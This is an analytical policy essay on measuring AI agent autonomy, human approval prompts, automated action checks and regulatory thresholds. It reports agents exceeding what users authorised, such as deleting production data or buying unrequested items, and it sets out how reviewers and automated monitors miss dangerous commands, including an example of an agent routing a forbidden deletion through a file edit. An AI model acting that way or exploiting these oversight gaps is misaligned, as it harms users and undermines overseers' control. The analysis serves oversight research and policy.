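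| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A rule that applied to autonomy scores of 7 and above would cover meeting reminders but not the handling of reactive chemicals. These ten clusters are extremes, so they can't show how closely risk and autonomy are related overall. Across all the clusters, Anthropic found few that were high on both, and it believes many of the riskiest were security evaluations rather than real attacks. It couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

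Anthropic also set no fixed criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgement, which let Claude take account of unexpected circumstances. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores to compare actions and giving little weight to any single score. A new version of Claude might score the same action differently.

Claude also classified 73% of the tool calls as having a human involved in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

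The figures for human involvement could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates an upper bound, but this holds only for involvement that appears in its records. If a customer's agent drafts letters and an employee reads them before posting, Anthropic's records may not show the employee's review.

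The sample also counts calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits 500 files has 500 times as many chances of being sampled as one that makes a single bank transfer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and programmers can test code and often restore an earlier version. This may partly explain why so few actions looked irreversible. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so a rare but dangerous use could be missing.

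### METR's time horizon

People often cite the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as evidence of how autonomous AI has become. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score the results.

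METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less, so the choice of success rate matters a great deal.

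The latest figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones, and the times people need for most of them are estimates.

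By the definitions used here, METR's time horizon measures capability, specifically the difficulty of the work an agent can do. METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also does not depend on what an agent is permitted to do. METR tests a model with nobody there to approve or correct its actions, so the model has the same horizon whether a company later makes it ask before every payment or lets it pay freely.

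The time horizon is also imprecise for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. METR (2026) reported in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon by 40%, which would reduce 12 hours to about seven. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

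The horizon estimates are also sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. The overall trend was more stable, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

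The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

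### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that turns in Claude Code lengthened steadily between model releases and that its own staff got better results while intervening less. It also contrasts METR's estimate of a nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes.

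Anthropic cautions that the last two figures aren't directly comparable, and there may be no real gap between them. One is the time a person would need for a task, and the other is the time the agent took. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so some of the longest turns may already be tasks of that size. The median turn lasts only 45 seconds, but that may be because many users have small jobs to do.

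A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. Few companies would let an employee make payments without supervision if half the payments went wrong.

Evidence from later in 2026 suggests that tests like METR's overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because the larger numbers are not METR measurements of the models concerned, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

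Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

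An overhang may still exist for some kinds of work. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the result can take much more effort. But some of the gap between what a model can do in a test and what people let it do may reflect sensible caution about tasks on which the model is unreliable.

### Measurements by others

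No other large model provider appears to have published comparable figures on approvals and interruptions. Anthropic followed its February study with an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. It mainly examined whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex work. The data again came from one company's coding product.

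Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reproduced Anthropic's turn-length measure using activity data from Claude Code and productivity data from GitHub, where programmers share code. Jellyfish counts a turn as everything the agent does between one human input and the next, whereas Anthropic counts the time until the agent stops. Such details could change the result considerably. For example, if clicking "approve" counts as human input, an hour of work with 20 approvals is 21 short turns. Otherwise, it may be one long turn.

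*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measures tool use without relying on a provider's private records. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein separated tools that only read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over those 16 months.

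Governments could use this method without asking any AI company for its logs. Stein demonstrates it on tools for financial transactions. Software development again has the largest share, with 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. But the figures only show what agents can do, and a public repository doesn't show whether someone approves each payment an agent makes with a tool.

### Could any of these numbers be a legal threshold?

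Turn length would make a poor threshold because developers could easily manipulate it. If a duty applied once a turn reached 30 minutes, a developer could make its agent ask a trivial question after 29. The duty would also depend on rare events, since even in January only about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes.

When a model scores autonomy, a company could be above the threshold one month and below it the next because someone updated the scoring model. A regulator could fix the model version and publish scored examples, but it would still need to show that the scores match human judgement, and providers shouldn't score themselves with their own models. The scores could be more useful for deciding which deployments to inspect first than for applying a threshold.

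A time horizon could trigger duties based on capability, such as a security test before a model's release, if the law allowed for the uncertainty in the estimates. A threshold of eight hours would have fallen inside the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the developer and the regulator could have disagreed about whether the model exceeded it. A time horizon would not work as a measure of autonomy, because every agent built on the same model would cross the threshold at once, including agents that ask permission for every action.

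Auto-approval is a more promising trigger because whether a session ran with approvals switched off is recorded, not estimated. The law could require extra safeguards whenever an agent that can move money runs in this mode. It would have to specify that only a person's approval counts. But the rule would treat a user who watches every action the same as one who has left the room.

Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve every action. It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions on them, but its data support the narrower point that counting approvals misses some oversight. However, none of its published rates measures whether people can intervene in time, so a law based on that standard would need other evidence.

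*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using records of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy level in advance. This usage data would inform decisions after a threshold has already applied. For example, a company might have to approve every refund at first, and could stop once the agent had handled several thousand correctly. The company would need to record errors as well as approvals. A good record on refunds would also be weak evidence of how the agent handles contracts.

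A regulator would probably benefit most from knowing how many irreversible actions an agent takes without a person's approval. Anthropic's headline figures don't give this number. In a sample of 998,481 calls, about 8,000 (0.8%) were irreversible actions and about 270,000 (27%) had no apparent human involvement. The overlap could be anything from zero to all 8,000. A model provider that can't link API calls into sessions would struggle to measure it, but the company running the agent could log each irreversible action and who approved it.

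## Whether approving every step is safer

The assumption behind rules based on autonomy levels is that, other things being equal, an agent is safer if a person has to approve each step. This is true only if people refuse the requests they should refuse. If they stop a share *r* of the harmful actions, the expected harm falls from *p* × *H* to (1 − *r*) × *p* × *H*. Approval is therefore an excellent safeguard when *r* is close to 1, but when *r* is close to 0 it delays the agent without making it much safer.

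### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of human approval. In auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. This check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

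A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, instead of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved it. The automated check then judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the disagreements, which are enough to work out the rest of this table.

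| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89.0%. If either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the check alone.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Perhaps the check tended to miss commands that also looked harmless to people.

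People seem to pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts had been clicking quickly from the start, some of the decline would reflect their habits rather than fatigue.

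A check can get a high block rate by blocking everything, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. That version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted.

Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode instead of requiring approval of each action, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

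### How far the result extends

In the experiment, approving every step was safer than no review but much less safe than automated review. Human reviewers let 910 of the 1,053 commands through, and all 1,053 would have gone through if nobody had checked them. The comparison with no review matters in practice because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and auto mode would add a check to those.

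Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the answer. It says that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes its models more practical for jobs lasting hours.

The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. A developer whose company's customer database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The figure for ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

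An independent experiment found that people were much better reviewers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and participants decided on the other ten. That group blocked 53.9%, but with only 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance.

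Several things could explain why Yan's participants did over four times as well as Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, whereas a computer command can be hard to read even for a programmer. The decisions took little more than two minutes altogether, so participants had no time to tire. More than a third of the requests deserved refusal, which soon gave participants reason to be suspicious. They did this well even though a reasonable user might have wanted some of the seven actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance. The value of *r* evidently depends a great deal on how an agent asks and how often its requests are bad.

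Others have questioned the automated check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, agrees that "confirmation fatigue" is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But Willison points out that the check still let through 11% of the commands, wants more independent confirmation, and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm. Restricting access works even if nobody is paying attention, but it rules out jobs that require that access. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported and attributed the difference to the workload.

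These doubts are good reasons not to rely on the check alone. They do not make the testers' performance any better.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

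These percentages don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm, because they leave out every session that wasn't flagged. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions.

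Users also chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic had encouraged this by warning that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The model's grades could also be wrong, and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. The comparison between modes supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence, since the experiment at least gave both reviewers the same commands.

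### Why people reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for routine commands that an attentive reviewer would approve too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because every planted command should have been refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Part of the difference may arise because a plan contains many steps, and a user who dislikes one may reject the whole plan. If users objected independently to 3% of steps, they would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without examining any step more closely.

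There are still good reasons to expect users to pay closer attention to plans than to single commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A single command often arrives while the user is busy with something else, and its purpose may be unclear. Changing a plan before work begins is also easy, whereas refusing a command partway through may leave the job half done. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that constant approvals defeat the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

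A person's approval is therefore probably most useful before work begins, when they can check whether the agent has understood the task and chosen a sensible approach. But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The user may just prefer another design, and Anthropic didn't test whether users would notice dangerous steps planted in plans. The agent may also do something that wasn't in the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even experienced developers tend to assume the agent will do what its plan says.

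Reviewing the finished work instead also has problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed hidden ones and remained highly confident.

Habit may also weaken such reviews. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality, and better code would also deserve more approvals and need fewer comments.

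### What older research predicts

Automation researchers have two names for failures of this kind. Automation complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system too little, and automation bias means accepting its advice despite evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues connect both to what Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less skill and awareness its operators retain for when it fails. Koopman has a similar concern about drivers who must suddenly take over from a Level 3 car.

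*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several things to do at once, and their shift is ending. The last two conditions apply to a programmer who approves an agent's commands between emails at the end of the workday.

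Removing the distractions may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies in which people had only one task. They still found automation bias, typically where the system's advice was hard to verify. They suggest reducing the mental effort each decision requires.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A permission prompt is a similar suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the action and is waiting for the user to agree.

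People also overlook things they rarely encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), expert radiologists at a hospital missed a much larger share of cancers in their daily work, where cancer is rare, than in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

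As agents improve, dangerous requests become rarer, so *p* falls. But under any safeguard based on approval, reviewers then get less practice at refusing and more reason to expect the next request to be harmless, so *r* probably falls too.

### When approval is still the safer choice

Requiring a person's approval makes most sense when the decisions are few, important and easy to understand.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then gradually tires. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it referred only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue and can't be used to set the number of prompts for real people.

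Fewer prompts don't guarantee more attention, either. A third group in Yan's experiment set its own rules beforehand and saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. These participants approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, though the experiment can't confirm this.

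Developers say they are more careful when more is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, although 33.6% admitted becoming less careful about requests over time. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But intending to be careful may not be enough. In the same survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

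One way to limit the number of requests is to ask only about actions with large consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets agents edit files in the user's project folders freely. They must ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. (A separate "autopilot" setting removes all confirmations.)

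An approval request also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the user had approved a command after seeing a prompt that did not explain how the command would affect the files. A request to run a script can look the same whether the script tidies a folder or empties it. A request to "delete 4,312 customer records, with no backup" would be much easier to judge. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line display of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review.

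A checkpoint can also involve more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand control back to a person who then changes the details of an action or adds missing context. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it is hard to do without reading the request.

People also know what they wanted, which an automated check has to infer. Anthropic's engineers found it especially hard to get their check to judge whether a user had authorised an action. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

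An agent that asks for approval only before it pays a supplier $50,000, and states the amount, recipient and reason, may therefore be safer than one that also asks before each of 300 earlier file operations. By the time the second agent requests the payment, its user may have stopped reading the requests. Yet Reavis's scale would put the first agent at Level 3 and the second at Level 1. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the first agent's user would be a Level 4 "approver". A rule that applied from Level 3 upward would cover the first agent on either scale, but would exempt the second on Reavis's scale.

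## Whether to grade the agent, the session or the single action

Some people let an agent edit files freely but approve each of its payments. A single autonomy level for that agent can't describe both arrangements. A rule-maker could instead assign a level to each session (one continuous stretch of work) or to each action. The choice would matter less if people always supervised an agent the same way, but many don't.

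### One product at several levels

In the command-line version of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab changes the permission mode. Users can also write standing rules that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Besides the quarter of interactive sessions that began with prompts off, Anthropic published two figures on these habits from June 2026, two months before auto mode became the default:

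- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands.
- 62% had bypassed prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 62% seems to include people who did this only once, so it doesn't show how much work went unsupervised. The standing rules are more telling because they stay in force. Some rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent list the files in a folder. But Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command at all, and another 43% allowed any command to a program such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, since a Python script can also delete files or send them elsewhere. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.)

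Standing permissions tend to build up, because annoying prompts give users a reason to add them and nothing comparable gives users a reason to remove them. Suppose a developer had declared in June that its coding agent "asks before running shell commands", which is Level 1 on Reavis's scale. If its customers behaved like Claude Code's, the declaration would have described the product as shipped but not the way many of them used it.

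Permissions can also expire. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval for a shell command is permanent for the project or command. Even then, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command fits an approved pattern but looks riskier, for instance if a command that only fetched a web page now also writes a file. The case study appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

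Switching to a mode that would be labeled less autonomous can reduce supervision. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside very broad standing rules, so the automated check covers every command they would have allowed. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a user with a standing rule allowing Python moves from auto mode to manual approval, Python commands then run with no prompt and no automated check, though the user probably expects to be supervising the agent more closely.

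The level can also change without anyone choosing it, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. A session might start in auto mode, which is roughly Level 3 on Reavis's scale, drop to Level 1 at 10:40 after a run of blocks, and go back up at 10:55 when the user presses two keys. An accurate label for that session would have to list each level and when it applied.

Companies can make an agent's autonomy level more stable by restricting their employees' choices. For example, Claude Code lets administrators turn auto mode off for everyone. A level is meaningful for a configuration that users can't change, and that kind is also the easiest to certify. But the level then applies to the locked configuration and is little help in judging how other customers use the same agent.

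### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. Suppose a manager at a retailer gives a supervising agent 1,000 customer complaints to resolve, then leaves for the day. The supervising agent creates ten sub-agents, and each needs its approval before refunding anyone. Nobody at the company reviews any of the refunds, but a register of these eleven agents would list the ten sub-agents as having low autonomy, because their user, the supervising agent, approves every refund. It would list the supervising agent at Level 5.

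Claude Code's auto mode raises the same problem in a product that many people already use. If the model that checks the agent's actions counts as the user, the agent is under constant supervision and has very little autonomy, but if only people count, it may work for an hour without supervision.

One fix is to define the user as the nearest person in the chain, which would put all eleven of the retailer's agents at Level 5. This describes human oversight more accurately, but it leaves out automated checks, which may work well. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A register should therefore record both whether anything independent checked each action and whether a person did.

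Delegation also makes it harder to say what an agent may do. Current login systems generally assume one identifiable user with fixed permissions, and IMDA notes that they work poorly when agents create sub-agents. A common principle is that a sub-agent may have only permissions that its parent has. 虎嗅网's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, describes software that enforces this. Each grant of authority in the software specifies the person it comes from, a budget, an expiry date and how many times agents may pass it on.

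The subset principle works for kinds of action. If the supervising agent can't delete customer accounts, neither can its sub-agents. It doesn't work for quantities unless the agents share a limit. Suppose the supervising agent may refund up to $1,000 in total and gives each of its ten sub-agents the same limit. No sub-agent has more authority than its parent, but together they can refund $10,000. The rule also has to require that

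*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

where *B* is the parent's budget and each *b* is the budget of one sub-agent. Any money the parent spends itself has to come out of *B* too.

IMDA is stricter and recommends that an agent's authority normally be non-transferable and that people not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. Every agent should have an identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is tied to a supervising agent, an investigator may have to follow several links before reaching a human.

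CBINEWS's *当智能体自主行动，责任该由谁承担？* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, considers an agent that is still monitoring support tickets after the employee who set it up has left the company. Its permissions are still tied to the former employee, and nobody has decided whether it now belongs to that employee's manager, the team or the company. A scale based on the user's involvement can't describe this agent properly until somebody takes it over.

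### Four actions in one session

The OECD's scale of human involvement is the easiest to apply to single actions. It runs from Level 1, where the system only makes recommendations, to Level 4, where it acts alone. The table compares two imaginary sessions in which an agent takes the same four actions under different rules.

| Action | Rule in Session A | Level | Rule in Session B | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
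| Read a file | Acts alone | 4 | Only recommends | 1 |
| Edit the file | Acts unless stopped | 3 | Acts if approved | 2 |
| Email a customer | Acts if approved | 2 | Acts unless stopped | 3 |
| Delete a database | Only recommends | 1 | Acts alone | 4 |
| **Highest level** | | 4 | | 4 |
| **Average level** | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

Sessions A and B have the same highest autonomy level and the same average, but only Session A is sensibly arranged. In Session B, a person has to open every file for the agent, yet the agent can delete the database without telling anyone.

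Grading a session by its highest level ensures that no session containing an unsupervised action gets a low grade. But it also gives high grades to harmless sessions, because almost every useful agent does something trivial without asking. CodeBuddy reads files freely, so nearly all its sessions would be at Level 4, along with those of any agent allowed to delete databases. A duty that began at Level 4 would apply to nearly everyone and would not separate the dangerous sessions from the rest.

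The average is worse. It treats the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as equal to the step from Level 3 to Level 4, although the levels are only ranked. It also depends on how often each action occurs. If the agent read 200 files instead of one, Session A would average 3.97 and Session B would average 1.03. Session B, the more dangerous one, would appear to have almost no autonomy. A developer could also lower its agent's average by requiring approval for harmless actions.

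Grading each action shows the difference, because the deletion is at Level 1 in one session and Level 4 in the other. A regulator could also use these grades to ask a precise question, such as whether an agent deleted any database without a person's approval.

However, a list of separate grades doesn't show how actions combine. Suppose the file in Session A is a script that the company's server runs every night. The agent adds a line that deletes the database, and the user, who could have stopped the edit, doesn't notice it. Only a person was supposed to delete the database, but the agent has caused the deletion by editing a file, which falls under a weaker rule. Or suppose the agent reads one customer's medical details and puts them in an email to another customer. The person who approves the email sees a polite and accurate message, and may not know where the details came from.

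### Two older objections to a single level

Engineers reached similar conclusions long before AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report contained the original ten-level scale. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that this scale mainly concerns choosing and carrying out actions, although machines also collect and interpret information. They therefore proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

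An accounts agent might by itself collect every invoice and compare each with the original order, then recommend which to pay and leave the payment to an employee. Its autonomy would be high on the first two functions, in the middle on the third and low on the last. Grading the four functions shows that the employee relies on the agent for everything they know about the invoice, whereas an action-by-action grade would record only that a person makes the payment. If the agent has missed a duplicate, the employee will probably pay twice, even if they read the request carefully.

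Parasuraman and colleagues also thought that a system's levels need not be fixed at the design stage. They discussed "adaptive automation", in which the division of work changes during use as the situation demands. Claude Code's return to manual approval is a simple example. This flexibility helps designers but makes it harder for a regulator to determine the system's level.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It found them unhelpful to designers and thought they drew attention to the computer at the expense of how the computer and its operators work together. A single level also couldn't describe a system that performs several functions at different levels at once. The task force wanted designers to state explicitly which functions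 and responsibilities belong to people and which to the computer, and to let this division vary between phases of a mission and ranks of command. For instance, a drone might fly itself to an area but leave a person to decide what to do there.

The board was advising people who design and buy military systems, and they can work with a long description of who does what. A law has to specify when a duty begins, which the board's framework doesn't do, so the board's criticism doesn't prove that levels are useless as triggers. It does suggest an alternative, which is to require a safeguard for any line in such a description, such as "the computer makes payments".

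### Rules for actions in China and Singapore

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. The sixth of its 38 items calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

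- decisions reserved exclusively for users
- decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that an agent may make autonomously

Users are to keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not go beyond what its user has authorised. In Session A, deleting the database could belong to the first group, emailing the customer to the second, and reading and editing files to the third. This is a guess, because the Opinions do not list decisions for any of the groups. Geopolitechs expects that whether an agent may place orders, submit government forms or approve loans will become a regulatory question.

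The Opinions base how strictly an agent is regulated on its setting and possible effects, not on its autonomy level. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permissible and may require filing, testing and product recalls. Developers of agents for office work or entertainment would mostly assess themselves. According to 虎嗅网, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, also treats the risks of agents separately and covers each stage from design to shutdown.

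The official text of the Opinions has no effective date, so it doesn't support the claim in some secondary accounts that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's question-and-answer session for the press gave no date either. In it, an official said that the three bodies would go on to improve the supporting policies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines".

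The date probably comes from a different set of rules. In April, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that interim rules on AI services with human-like personalities would take effect on 15 July, and *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) confirms that they did. All three bodies behind the Opinions were among the five that issued those rules, so the two documents are easy to confuse.

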